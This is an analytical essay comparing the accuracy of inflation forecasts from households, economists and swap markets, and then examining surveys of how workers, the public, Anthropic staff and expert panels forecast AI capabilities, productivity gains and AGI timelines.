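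Separating the parts takes a statistical model, and the models disagree. Kim and colleagues compared several estimates of the inflation that investors expected five to ten years ahead, and in 2019 these ranged from 2.0% to 2.4%. The five-to-ten-year breakeven also tends to rise and fall with oil prices from week to week (a correlation of 0.18 since 1999), though it isn't clear why today's oil price should matter for inflation that far off. Traders may be judging inflation by a conspicuous price, as shoppers do. But the correlation is 0.36 in weeks when expected stock-market volatility moves sharply, so some of it probably reflects the general mood of investors, which affects both oil and bonds.

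Inflation swaps are a cleaner measure of expected inflation at short horizons. Bloomberg's *Swaps Predict Inflation When All Else Comes Up Short* (2023) gives an example based on $1,000. One side agrees to pay $1,027 in a year, and the other agrees to pay $1,000 plus actual inflation, which comes to $1,040 if the CPI rises 4%. The fixed rate, here 2.7%, is roughly the inflation rate traders expect.

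Diercks, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *The Swaps Strike Back*, point out that the two sides of a swap exchange only the net difference at the end, $13 here, which makes swaps less prone to liquidity trouble than TIPS. The risk premium also seems small over one year, as they cite a model that puts it at about zero on average, with a typical size of 0.12 points, compared with 0.31 points at five years.

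Inflation swaps run three months behind the calendar. A one-year swap agreed on January 8, 2023 paid out on the change in prices from October 2022 to October 2023. Traders already knew the November figure, so only eleven of the twelve months were a forecast. Diercks and colleagues remove the known month before scoring, so that the score covers only the months traders had to predict.

Even without a premium, a swap rate would differ from an economist's forecast. Suppose there is an 80% chance of 2% inflation and a 20% chance of 7%. Economists tend to report the most likely outcome, 2%, while a swap rate should be near the probability-weighted average, 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 7 = 3%. The economist's forecast would be closer four times out of five, but the swap rate would have a lower average squared error because it misses by less when inflation is 7%. People who try to infer beliefs about AI from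 market prices face all of these problems, and they also have no bond that pays out on AGI to work from.

### The ranking up to 2021

The older benchmark, *Do Macro Variables, Asset Markets, or Surveys Forecast Inflation Better?* (Ang, Bekaert and Wei, 2007), found that surveys forecast inflation best, and that professionals did better than the Michigan households. It was a weak test of markets, though, because no swap market had a long enough record yet, so the paper had to use models of bond yields.

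Economists at the Cleveland Fed updated the comparison in *Whose Inflation Expectations Best Predict Inflation?* (2021), scoring forecasts from January 1987 to April 2021. Blue Chip forecasts were the most accurate. The Cleveland Fed's own model, which combines bond yields, swap rates and some survey forecasts, ranked in the middle, and the Michigan households were the least accurate for every measure of inflation tested. From late 2012, when the Atlanta Fed's survey of firms became available, the firms were about as accurate as Blue Chip.

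The professionals were reliably more accurate than households but had no clear advantage over a simple statistical model that uses little besides past inflation. Over those later years the root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared miss) was 0.93 points for Blue Chip, 0.89 for the firms and 1.04 for the model. The differences among the three were not statistically significant.

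Professionals did not outperform households in every study. Both the Cleveland commentary and Diercks and colleagues mention a 2015 study by Coibion and Gorodnichenko in which households in the Michigan survey beat the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Diercks and colleagues trace that result to 2009–2011, when inflation fell less after the financial crisis than standard economic models implied.

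### What changed in the pandemic

Gourio and Sarma scored the median one-year-ahead forecasts against CPI inflation twelve months later. They left out forecasts made between March 2019 and March 2020, whose outcomes fell in a pandemic that nobody could have expected. The mean absolute errors, in percentage points, are:

| Forecasts made | Blue Chip | Michigan | New York Fed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2013 to February 2019 | 0.70 | 1.22 | 1.83 |
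| April 2020 to December 2023 | 2.57 | 2.18 | 2.55 |
| Both periods | 1.44 | 1.60 | 2.11 |

The professionals' typical forecast error more than tripled. The households' errors grew too but less than doubled, which made the Michigan survey more accurate than Blue Chip and the New York survey about as accurate. Household expectations began rising in early 2020, as soon as the pandemic hit, while the professionals lowered theirs. Households also expected the later inflation to last longer than the professionals did. The households' advantage ended in the first half of 2023.

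Interest-rate setters underestimated inflation, as the professionals did. In December 2020 the median member of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee projected core inflation (which leaves out food and energy) of 1.8% for 2021, but it was 4.5%. A year later the committee's median projection for 2022 was 2.7%, while professionals in two surveys forecast 2.3% and 2.5%. Actual core inflation that year was 4.7%. Gourio and Sarma note that the two groups use similar macroeconomic frameworks, so their agreement was poor evidence that they were right.

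One obvious objection is that households always forecast too high, so they were bound to look clever once inflation rose. Before the pandemic their average error was +1.11 points in the Michigan survey and +1.74 in the New York one. Blue Chip was also too high, by 0.51. These are close to the mean absolute errors of 1.22, 1.83 and 0.70, which means that nearly all of the households' misses were in the same direction. So Gourio and Sarma subtracted each group's average past error from all of its forecasts and scored them again:

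| Forecasts made | Blue Chip − 0.51 | Michigan − 1.11 | New York Fed − 1.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2013 to February 2019 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 1.03 |
| April 2020 to December 2023 | 3.01 | 2.48 | 2.49 |
| Both periods | 1.56 | 1.46 | 1.61 |

In calm years the correction removes a third or more of the households' error and still leaves the professionals ahead. In the pandemic years it *widens* the gap in the households' favour, from 0.39 to 0.53 points for Michigan. An invented example shows why. Say inflation is 8% one year and 3% the next:

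| Forecaster | Forecasts | Misses | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 5%, 5% | 3, 2 | 2.5 |
| Household − 1.11 | 3.89%, 3.89% | 4.11, 0.89 | 2.5 |
| Economist | 3%, 2.5% | 5, 0.5 | 2.75 |
| Economist − 0.51 | 2.49%, 1.99% | 5.51, 1.01 | 3.26 |

The household's forecasts were too low when inflation was rising and too high when it was falling, so lowering them would make the first less accurate and the second more accurate. The economist's forecasts were too low in both years, so lowering them would make both less accurate.

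The correction is fair because anyone could have made it in 2020 from the record at the time. However, it assumes that households overestimate inflation by a fixed number of points. If they overestimate in proportion to inflation instead, so that 4% feels like 8%, a correction based on years of 1% or 2% inflation is too small for 2022. Either way, a constant upward bias can't explain the result.

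### Why households did better

Economists' first explanation is extrapolation, meaning that people assume inflation will stay at its current rate. In 2021 that was a better guess than the Federal Reserve's 2% target. Inflation was 5.4% over the year to June 2021 and 9.1% a year later, so copying the current rate would have missed by 3.7 points and forecasting 2% would have missed by 7.1. But copying did worse once inflation was falling. Inflation was 8.6% in May 2022 and 4% in May 2023, so copying would have missed by 4.6 points and the 2% forecast by only 2.

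Extrapolation fits the New York survey well, since its median follows actual inflation with a lag of almost exactly one year. It fits the Michigan survey poorly, because the median there rose much less than inflation did. The Michigan households therefore also expected inflation to fall, but more slowly than the professionals did. Extrapolation also can't explain the rise in expectations in spring 2020, because inflation had not yet risen.

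That early rise suggests that households noticed something professionals missed, possibly from prices and shortages in shops. Gourio and Sarma cite research showing that households had a fairly accurate idea of current inflation until mid-2022, so they were at least paying attention. But the study did not compare households' forecasts with the prices they paid, and older people reacted early in 2021 even though their own prices had risen less, which counts against a simple version of the idea. If Gennaioli and colleagues are right, older people reacted early because they remembered the 1970s, a period the professionals' models did not reflect. Economists who fit their models to thirty years of low inflation are also forecasting from a limited sample.

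Luck is harder to rule out than the size of the tables suggests. The 45 monthly forecasts from April 2020 to December 2023 each cover a year, so consecutive forecasts overlap by eleven months and all 45 together span less than five years of outcomes. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 pushed up inflation, and the households hadn't foreseen the invasion either. Gourio and Sarma themselves note that a well-founded forecast can fail because of an event nobody expected.

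Another possibility is that household expectations drove inflation, for instance because people who expect higher prices buy sooner, which would make the households' forecasts partly self-fulfilling. Gourio and Sarma point out that the professionals could see the household surveys every month and could have taken this into account.

### How swaps did over the same years

Gourio and Sarma leave markets out, and Diercks and colleagues leave households out, so the three-way comparison after 2020 has to go through Blue Chip. Diercks and colleagues set one-year swap rates against Blue Chip's consensus for 218 months, from September 2004 to October 2022:

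| | Swaps: mean absolute error | Blue Chip: mean absolute error | Months when swaps were closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All months | 1.38 | 1.35 | 56.0% |
| Without months when swaps implied deflation | 1.29 | 1.34 | 57.5% |
| Months with inflation above its median (about 2%) | 1.44 | 1.63 | 68.1% |

Swaps were closer more often, but their average error was slightly larger because of a few very large misses. They implied falling prices in eight months of the financial crisis, in three months at the start of the pandemic and in January 2015. Forced selling and thin trading probably distorted swap prices in those months. Without those twelve months, swaps have the smaller average error, but the researchers chose to drop them knowing how things turned out. The result would be more convincing if they had fixed the exclusion rule in 2004.

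Diercks and colleagues report that swaps have had lower squared and absolute errors than Blue Chip since March 2020, though neither has done well. The Bloomberg column goes further, praising the swaps that traders arranged in spring 2022, when inflation was 8.6%. Those swaps pointed to inflation of about 4% a year later, and it was 4%. That was an impressive forecast, and professionals and households who expected inflation to stay high would have done worse.

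But the year before, a market-based forecast was further off than the surveys. From June 2021 into that autumn, the Cleveland Fed model's forecasts averaged 2.2%, while the surveys of households, economists and firms ranged from about 2.5% to 4.7%. Inflation over the year to June 2022 was 9.1%. Traders whose prices implied a quick return to normal were wrong in 2021 and right in 2022, so scoring only the second year would overstate their accuracy.

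Both swaps and the Michigan households therefore beat professionals after 2020. It is unclear which of the two was better, because the studies use different Blue Chip surveys and slightly different forecast windows. Diercks and colleagues also include no forecasts made after October 2022, so they miss the months when swaps and households would have differed most.

### The jump in spring 2025

Household inflation expectations jumped again in spring 2025, when new US tariffs were in the news, although actual inflation barely moved. In September, before the outcomes were known, Gourio and Sarma wrote that consumers might well be too pessimistic, but that after 2020 their forecasts deserved some attention.

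Ryser reported in *1Y Inflation Views Highest In 18Mos* that the New York median rose by 0.45 points to 3.58% in March 2025. The Michigan median was much higher, at 6.5% in April and 6.6% in May.

| Forecast made | Survey | Forecast | Inflation over the next 12 months | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | New York Fed | 3.1% | 2.4% | +0.7 |
| March 2025 | New York Fed | 3.6% | 3.3% | +0.3 |
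| April 2025 | Michigan | 6.5% | 3.8% | +2.7 |
| May 2025 | Michigan | 6.6% | 4.2% | +2.4 |

On these numbers, the New York households forecast inflation very well. The Michigan households did worse than a forecast of 2%, which would have missed by 1.8 points in April and 2.2 in May. Subtracting Michigan's earlier average error of 1.11 points from its forecasts would have cut its misses to about 1.6 points in April and 1.3 in May.

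The New York result is due in large part to the war with Iran, which respondents could not have had in mind. Inflation was 2.4% over the year to February 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026), before the war pushed up the price of oil. Angry Bear's *What the Consumer Price(s) Index for All Urban Consumers is Reporting Today* (2026) reproduces the official breakdown, in which energy prices rose 17.9% over the year to April while inflation without food and energy was 2.8%. The headline rate reached 3.8% in the bureau's *Consumer Price Index* release for April and 4.2% in its *Consumer Price Index Summary* for May. Had inflation stayed at 2.4%, the New York forecast of March 2025 would have been 1.2 points too high and the Michigan ones more than 4. People were worried about tariffs, but their forecasts scored better because of the war, and mean absolute error doesn't distinguish between the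 two causes of inflation.

Party politics explains part of the gap between the surveys. Hajdini and colleagues found that in April 2025 the average forecast of Democrats in the Michigan sample was more than 10 points above that of Republicans. The share of Democrats in the sample had risen from 30% to 35% since the end of 2023, while it had fallen in two other surveys. Matching the sample to the party mix of the population lowers Michigan's mean forecast for April by about 2 points. Hajdini and colleagues emphasise this result, but Michigan's headline figure is the median, which falls by only 0.4 or 0.5 points. The adjusted median of about 6% would still have been more than 2 points too high. Democrats and Republicans had paid much the same prices, so those prices can't explain a 10-point gap. The gap seems more likely to come from the explanations people had accepted for what was about to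 happen.

### The jump in March 2026

When the war raised fuel prices a year later, households responded to an increase they could see at every petrol station. *US Consumer Inflation Expectations Rise in September* (Taborda, 2025) and the news updates that run with it report the New York Fed's monthly readings. Expected growth in gasoline prices over the next year rose from 2.8% in January 2026 to 4.1% in February and 9.4% in March, the highest since March 2022. The median forecast of overall inflation rose from 3.0% to 3.4%.

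Gasoline accounts for only part of that rise. It makes up roughly 3% of the official basket, so a 5.3-point increase in expected gasoline inflation should add about 0.16 points to the total, but households added 0.4. The New York Fed's *Short-Term Inflation Expectations Increase as Gas Price Growth Expectations Spike* (2026) shows that expected food inflation also rose, by 0.7 points to 6%, and expected rent inflation by 1.2 points to 7.1%. Medians of separate questions don't add up exactly, but the increases in gasoline, food and rent together imply a rise of about 0.4 points, so these figures don't show households giving too much weight to gasoline prices.

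Consumers did not expect the shock to last. Their forecast for inflation three years ahead rose by only 0.1 percentage points to 3.1%, and their five-year forecast stayed at 3.0%. In *Iran war gives U.S. consumers the inflation jitters* (2026), Axios interpreted this as a sign that they expected a one-time surge and had not lost faith in the Federal Reserve. In April, gasoline price expectations fell back considerably, though the one-year forecast for overall inflation edged up to 3.6% (New York Fed, 2026).

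The official figures needed to judge the March 2026 forecast will come out in April 2027. So far the forecast doesn't look exaggerated. Prices rose 0.6% in April, 0.5% in May, 0.6% in September and 0.4% in October, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index News Release* (2026) and its earlier releases. That makes 2.1% in those four months alone. The energy index rose a further 7.8% over April and May, most of the way to the 9.4% that households expected for gasoline over the whole year.

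Some inflation forecasts from these years will never be scored, even though inflation is about as well defined as any quantity people forecast. The government shutdown of autumn 2025 stopped the bureau from collecting October's prices. Poleg's running scorecard of the New York survey, *Consumer inflation expectations vs. reality*, therefore leaves October 2024 blank. *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms* (Cameron, 2026) explains that the bureau also could not give a twelve-month rate for October 2026, because it had no figure from the year before.

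### Which forecaster does best depends on conditions

Diercks and colleagues tested whether the better forecaster changes with the state of the economy. For each month they subtracted the swap's squared error from Blue Chip's, then plotted the expected difference against inflation and against unemployment. The Blue Chip economists had smaller errors than swaps when inflation was below about 2%, and larger errors when it was higher. The economists also did better when unemployment was very high, as in the financial crisis and the first months of the pandemic. Averaged over all conditions, the test found no significant difference between the two, because the periods when the economists did better offset those when swaps did.

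The economists' forecasts barely move, which explains much of this pattern. The variance of Blue Chip's forecasts was 0.26, compared with 1.36 for swaps and 4.28 for actual inflation. Forecasts near 2% are accurate as long as inflation stays near 2%. Forecasters may also keep their forecasts steady for reasons that have little to do with inflation, such as not wanting to look erratic to clients.

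Since the two kinds of forecast fail at different times, combining them helps. A plain average of the swap rate and the Blue Chip forecast had a mean squared error of 3.79, against 3.93 for Blue Chip alone and 4.03 for swaps. Diercks and colleagues also let the weights vary with the swap rate. Their model gives the two equal weight when swaps imply 1% inflation, more weight to swaps above that, and almost none to swaps when they imply substantial deflation. Using only the data available at the time of each forecast, the model had an error of 3.87, compared with 4.12 for the plain average over the same months. The gain is modest and depends on recognizing when swap prices are implausible.

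No one has found such a sign for households. In early 2020, anyone choosing by past record would have picked Blue Chip, but Michigan's forecasts were more accurate for the next three years. Someone who then switched to Michigan because it had performed best during the pandemic would have expected 6.5% inflation by April 2025.

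## Using AI and forecasting AI: surveys of workers, the public and laboratory staff

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, has logs of how people use Claude, so it can compare a person's answers about AI with a record of what they did with it. This can help show whether people base their forecasts about AI on their own contact with it. D'Acunto and colleagues made a similar comparison for groceries and found that shoppers base their inflation forecasts partly on the prices of what they buy.

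### What Claude users expect of the next year

Anthropic launched its Economic Index Survey in April 2026 and published the first results that June. It invited a random sample of Claude users and linked their answers to as many as 20 of each person's sessions from mid-May to early June. Excluding anyone with fewer than five sessions left about 9,700 people. They said what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own today, and what share they expected it to be able to do in 12 months, choosing from five bands between "almost none" and "nearly all". Close to six in ten chose a higher band for next year, and more than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then.

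People in occupations where the logs already show Claude doing many of the tasks said that AI could do a larger share of their work today. Respondents with at least 15 years of experience put the share about 10 percentage points lower than those in their first year, and respondents in high-income countries put it about 10 points lower than those elsewhere. People who delegated more whole tasks to Claude, with little further input, also gave higher estimates.

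Workers in different occupations expected about the same increase over the next year in the share of their work that AI can do, even though their estimates for today were very different. If a software engineer says that AI can do 50% of her work now and 65% next year, a construction manager might say 20% and 35%. The expected increase did not vary with country income or years of experience either.

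Much of the variation in the answers about today probably reflects real differences between jobs, since each person was describing her own and AI can do more of some jobs than of others. Experienced workers often said that AI lacks the judgment and knowledge of context that their work needs, a gap that newcomers may not have learned to notice. As with groceries, the error comes when someone treats her own case as representative of the whole economy.

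The survey does not establish that personal contact has no effect on forecasts. It measures perceived AI ability, which is a level, while perceived inflation is a rate of change. A shopper in an expensive city has no reason to expect faster inflation than a shopper in a cheap one. The closer parallel to perceived inflation would be how much more AI can do for a person than it could a year ago, but the survey's two questions about tasks cover only today and next year.

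Anthropic interprets the uniform gain as a "rising tide", with AI improving broadly across all kinds of work. That may be right, but the answer format could also produce a uniform gain. With only five bands, nearly everyone who expects "somewhat more than now" would choose the next band up. Or people may have little personal evidence about the pace of AI progress and borrow the same story from the news, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence that they are right.

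The sample is also unrepresentative of the general public. About 30% of respondents work in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% of respondents are women. Causation could run in either direction in the link with delegation. People who hand over whole tasks learn what AI can finish alone, but people who already believe AI can do their work are also the most willing to hand it over.

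### Use and worry

People who use AI more tend to worry about it less. Anthropic (2026) also commissioned a general poll, the Public Record, in which YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about AI causing job losses and 46% worried about becoming mentally dependent on it. Among people who did not use it at all, the figures were 70% and 62%.

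Daily users were less worried about AI, although contact with a technology might be expected to make its dangers easier to imagine. Anthropic suggests that these users may have learned skills that make them feel safer, or may have seen what AI can't do. It also points to a selection effect. About 6% of respondents used AI every day both at work and at home, and nearly two-thirds of them described themselves as early adopters of new technology, compared with 30% of the public. These people were probably less worried even before they started using AI.

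Answers about dependency on AI suggest that some worries have little to do with personal experience. About a fifth of the people who worried about dependency said they would feel significant disruption if AI vanished tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who did not worry.

When people lack experience of AI, they may draw on older technologies. The most common fears in the poll were job loss, dependency and misinformation, which Anthropic notes have precedents in automation, smartphones and social media respectively. Fewer people worried about AI "going rogue", which has precedents only in fiction. This ranking fits Tversky and Kahneman's argument that people judge events to be more likely when examples come easily to mind, but it also fits a sober judgment that the familiar harms are more likely.

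Respondents to the Economic Index Survey also judged other people's jobs very differently from their own. Only 10% thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their job within a year, slightly below the normal yearly rate of job loss in the United States. Yet more than a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing their job above 60%. Even if everyone else had answered zero, the average forecast for junior colleagues would exceed 20%, well above the normal rate. Early-career workers were the most concerned about losing their jobs, so the respondents may have noticed something real. But most people know their own job firsthand and their colleagues' prospects partly from talk about AI and entry-level work. Unlike a forecast about AGI, this one can be checked in 2027.

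### The public and Anthropic's staff

Anthropic's employees and the general public differ much more in their contact with AI. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, put mostly the same questions to 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees in August 2026. According to a Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the adults came from a volunteer online panel, and the researchers weighted their answers to match the US population. The staff poll ran inside the company, covered every department and was unweighted.

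One set of questions listed eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and asked when AI could do each as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anyone would use it that way. The two groups gave similar answers about what AI can do now. Their answers about 2030 were far apart:

| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
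| Average share of own working hours that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of own job by 2030 | 5% | More than half |
| With AI, a task takes a quarter of the time or less (people who use AI at work) | 26% | 59% |
| US economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The first row slightly understates the gap. The adults could answer "don't know", while the staff could only skip a question. Depending on the question, between 12% and 21% of the adults answered "don't know". The researchers dropped those answers, so the 39% is a share of adults with an opinion. As a share of all adults asked, it would be between 31% and 34%.

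When the pollsters asked a fresh sample of 7,613 adults in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen to 44%, the largest change on any question. The implied growth rate rose only from 5.4% to 5.6%. A five-point rise in a month is large for a belief about 2030. News about AI and science could have caused it, as could ordinary differences between two volunteer samples.

The researchers calculated growth forecasts from each person's answers using Anthropic's own economic model, rather than asking either group for them directly. The questions covered AI's abilities, how widely people would use it, how independently it would work, how much time it would save and how quickly displaced workers would find new jobs. An economy growing 5.4% a year doubles in about 13 years, and one growing 17.1% a year doubles in a little over four. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three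 wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) describes the scenarios the company published with that model. The most extreme has growth of 15% a year and AI doing nearly all knowledge work, and the median employee's answers imply faster growth than that. Someone who gave answers that seemed plausible about her own job may never have considered the economy those answers imply, and might not accept it.

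In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. This resembles the way shoppers infer national inflation from their own baskets, though a general belief that AI is powerful would also raise both answers. The data support Sacher and colleagues' conclusion that the two groups share a theory of the labour market but differ in their beliefs about what AI will be able to do. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* reports that the researchers also attribute this difference to different experience of AI's abilities, but the evidence for that is much thinner.

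### Why the staff expect more

Anthropic's employees have experience with AI that most people lack. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 the company's AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Employees produced more after they adopted new AI tools than before, and the company wrote more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. Zhou (2026) adds in *How AI Is Reshaping Work* that Claude writes over 80% of the code the company merges. A person who works this way has good evidence that AI can take over much of one kind of office job. Anthropic's *Economics* page lists a companion text, *Working at the frontier shapes expectations for the future*, whose title implies that the work causes the expectations.

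But Anthropic's staff are a self-selected group. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was built around the fear that AI could end humanity. That fear only makes sense if AI is going to become extremely capable, so people who joined because of it would have expected Nobel-level AI before they started, whether the prospect thrilled or frightened them. "Selected for optimism" is therefore slightly misleading, since the belief they share is about how fast AI will advance. The article also describes some staff as "IPO hopefuls". Anthropic has since become a public company worth about a trillion dollars, and employees who own part of it have a financial reason to believe in a future where AI does most work.

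A gap between insiders and the public has existed across the AI field for some time. In surveys that Pew Research Center (2025) carried out in 2024, AI experts were far more positive than the US public about AI's potential, including its effect on jobs. These surveys can't show whether experience or self-selection explains the gap, because AI experts have both worked with AI more than most people and chosen to build a career on it. Opinions also varied among the experts, and men were more optimistic than women. Anthropic compared an unweighted staff poll with a public sample weighted by sex, age and education, so demographics may explain some of the gap it found.

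Heavy use could also change people's beliefs without making those beliefs more accurate. Someone who works with agents all day will easily recall examples of AI success, but will struggle to recall the many tasks that nobody in her office would think of giving to an agent. As in the first account, her forecast rises because of what she sees, but her office is a poor sample of the economy because most American jobs do not consist of writing code or processing contracts.

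Comparing the two surveys narrows down somewhat why laboratory staff forecast faster progress than the public. Claude users differed in their views of what AI can do today but expected the same gain. Staff and the public had similar views of today's AI but expected very different gains. If ordinary use of AI raised people's estimates of its pace, users whose jobs Claude already mostly does should have expected larger gains than construction managers, but they didn't. Ordinary use seems to teach people what AI can do now, which would mean the staff's faster forecasts have another source, such as watching successive models arrive from inside the company, or beliefs and interests they already had.

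That inference is only moderately strong. The Claude users were forecasting their own tasks 12 months ahead, while the staff were forecasting a list of tasks that included scientific discovery four years ahead. A small difference in expected yearly progress could go undetected when answers are limited to five bands and still become large by 2030. Anthropic explicitly tested whether the gain was uniform across occupation, country and years of experience, but for delegation it reported that people who delegated more gave higher figures for both today and next year.

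Employees and the public rated AI's present ability similarly, which is weak evidence against the simplest version of the financial explanation. Employees who were only promoting the product would presumably have rated today's AI higher than the public did. An interest in the company's future could still affect forecasts more than descriptions of the present, because nobody can yet show that a forecast for 2030 is wrong.

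These surveys cannot separate what staff learned at Anthropic from what they already believed when they applied, because that requires asking the same people more than once, as the grocery study did. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time, but they tracked output, not beliefs. If Anthropic polled new employees in their first week and again a year later, it could measure how much of the gap was there when they joined. It could also compare the 59% of staff who report that tasks take a quarter of the time or less with the 26% of American AI users who report the same. If the two groups' forecasts for 2030 still differed greatly, experience of time savings could not be the main reason.

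### Whether people can tell how much AI helps them

When the researchers broke down the difference between 5.4% and 17.1% growth, beliefs about the time savings in the table contributed the most. Suppose AI is suited to half of a person's work. If it cuts the time for that half to a quarter, the whole job takes 62.5% as long as before, and the person can produce 1.6 times as much. If it only halves that time, the job takes 75% as long and the person can produce 1.33 times as much. (This arithmetic is much simpler than Anthropic's model.) The largest part of the disagreement about growth therefore depends on time savings that people report from daily experience, and there is direct evidence on how well they judge them.

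In early 2025, METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers, randomly deciding for each task whether they could use AI tools. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had actually made them about 19% slower.

The slowdown is out of date. METR ran a second trial with better tools in late 2025, and its estimates leaned towards a speedup but were too uncertain to rule out no effect. By then many developers were reluctant to do any tasks without AI, which made a fair comparison harder. AI agents have improved a great deal since, and the rise in Anthropic employees' output as they adopted new tools is better evidence about 2026 than a trial of 16 developers using the tools of early 2025.

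The developers' misjudgment may outlast the slowdown, because they never see how long the same task would have taken without AI. They have to imagine it, and an afternoon of watching code appear on the screen may feel faster than one spent typing. Personal experience is a fairly good guide to whether AI can finish a task, but a much poorer guide to how much time it saved.

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, and published the results in May. It asked separately about speed (how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more useful work people were producing). The median answer for speed was 3 times. Three differently worded questions about value had median answers between 1.4 and 2 times.

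AI can speed up a researcher's work by more than it raises the value of that work. Suppose a researcher without AI spends a 40-hour week on an analysis. With AI, the analysis takes 30 hours, and she uses the other 10 to build charts and dashboards that would have taken 80 hours by hand. She now does in one week what would have taken her 120 hours, so she is 3 times as fast. But she would never have spent 80 hours on the dashboards, because they add little. If the analysis is worth 10 and the dashboards 4, the value of her week rises from 10 to 14, which is only 1.4 times as much. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's staff surveys count tasks like the dashboards when they report their productivity gains, which would inflate their answers.

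METR also has doubts about its own respondents' answers. Seven of them claimed gains of 10 times or more on at least two of the value questions, and METR looked at what they had produced. It was confident that the two with public work to inspect had overstated their gains. Two more claims seemed doubtful, one person did appear to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, and the other two gave too little information to judge. These seven were chosen for their extreme answers, and METR still considers the overall averages plausible. However, only about 2% of the people it contacted by email responded, and people who are enthusiastic about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it.

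The same survey offers a closer parallel with perceived inflation than the Economic Index does, because one of its questions covered both the past and the future. The median respondent put the value gain from AI at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. Repeating last year's increase of 0.7 would have given 2.7, and repeating its proportional growth would have given about 3.1. The median forecast therefore implies that progress will slow, so respondents were not extrapolating their recent experience, or at least not fully. If AI keeps improving as fast as they say it did in the past year, their forecast will prove too cautious.

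As in Anthropic's surveys, people who used AI more reported larger gains, as did those who had used AI tools for longer and those who worked with coding agents. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, for which METR offers four possible reasons. Its staff know about the 2025 trial, so they may have corrected their estimates towards the truth, or given the trial too much weight and corrected too far. They may also do different kinds of work from the other respondents, or be less free to switch to tasks where AI helps most. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

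Remembering the 2025 trial may just as plausibly make METR's staff underestimate their productivity. The trial covered 16 people using much weaker tools, but staff remember it vividly, and it probably comes to mind whenever they feel productive. Knowing about a bias can improve an estimate or push it too far the other way, and the survey can't show which happened because it didn't measure true productivity. METR could tell a random half of its next respondents about the trial before they answer, much as Salle and colleagues gave randomly chosen Dutch people different inflation histories. Comparing the halves would show how much knowing about the trial lowers estimates, but METR would need another trial to learn whether the lower estimates are more accurate.

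## AI timelines from the public, experts, superforecasters and markets

Anthropic never asks the same person the same poll question twice, so its polls can't show how an individual's forecast changes as AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the same people repeatedly since June 2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with top records in past forecasting tournaments). Bond prices can also reflect AI timelines, because investors who expected AI to transform the economy soon should price long-term loans differently.

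### Who is on the panel

The institute's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys that quantify people's beliefs about AI. At its launch the panel had 339 experts: 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists. It also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public. Not everyone answers every survey. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public took part in August and September 2025.

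The public group consists largely of people who were especially engaged participants in earlier research. The institute weights their answers to match the US population, which can correct for too many graduates but not for too many people who enjoy answering surveys about the future. Such people probably follow AI news more closely than most Americans do, so the true gap between experts and the public may be wider than it is in LEAP's figures.

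Experts from different professions gave similar forecasts. In the first three waves, the institute ran 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups and found statistically significant differences in 32 (7.8%), when chance would produce about 5%. This fits poorly with the idea that people who build AI expect faster progress because of what they see at work, and with the large gap between Anthropic's staff and the public. But only 20 of the 76 industry members worked at one of five leading AI companies, too few to detect any but a very large difference.

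### When the panel expects AGI

LEAP asked about AGI in its eighth wave, from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that costs no more than five times as much as human labour and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The standard for comparison is 2025 performance.

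Panellists first gave the probability that AGI would arrive before 2100. The median was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. Panellists then forecast the year of arrival, assuming that AGI would come before 2100. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. On the same assumption, experts put a 25% chance on arrival by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

It is easy to read these answers as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, but the assumption matters. Multiplying each conditional probability by 80% gives the unconditional one:

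| AGI by | If it comes before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

A 50% overall chance lies halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median is around 2057. The superforecasters' unconditional median must also be later than 2047, but the institute's post doesn't include the quartiles needed to calculate it.

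The calculation combines several medians as if one person had given them all. The institute could instead work out each expert's unconditional date and report the median, which might differ from 2057 by some years. An expert who gives AGI less than a 50% chance this century has no such date before 2100.

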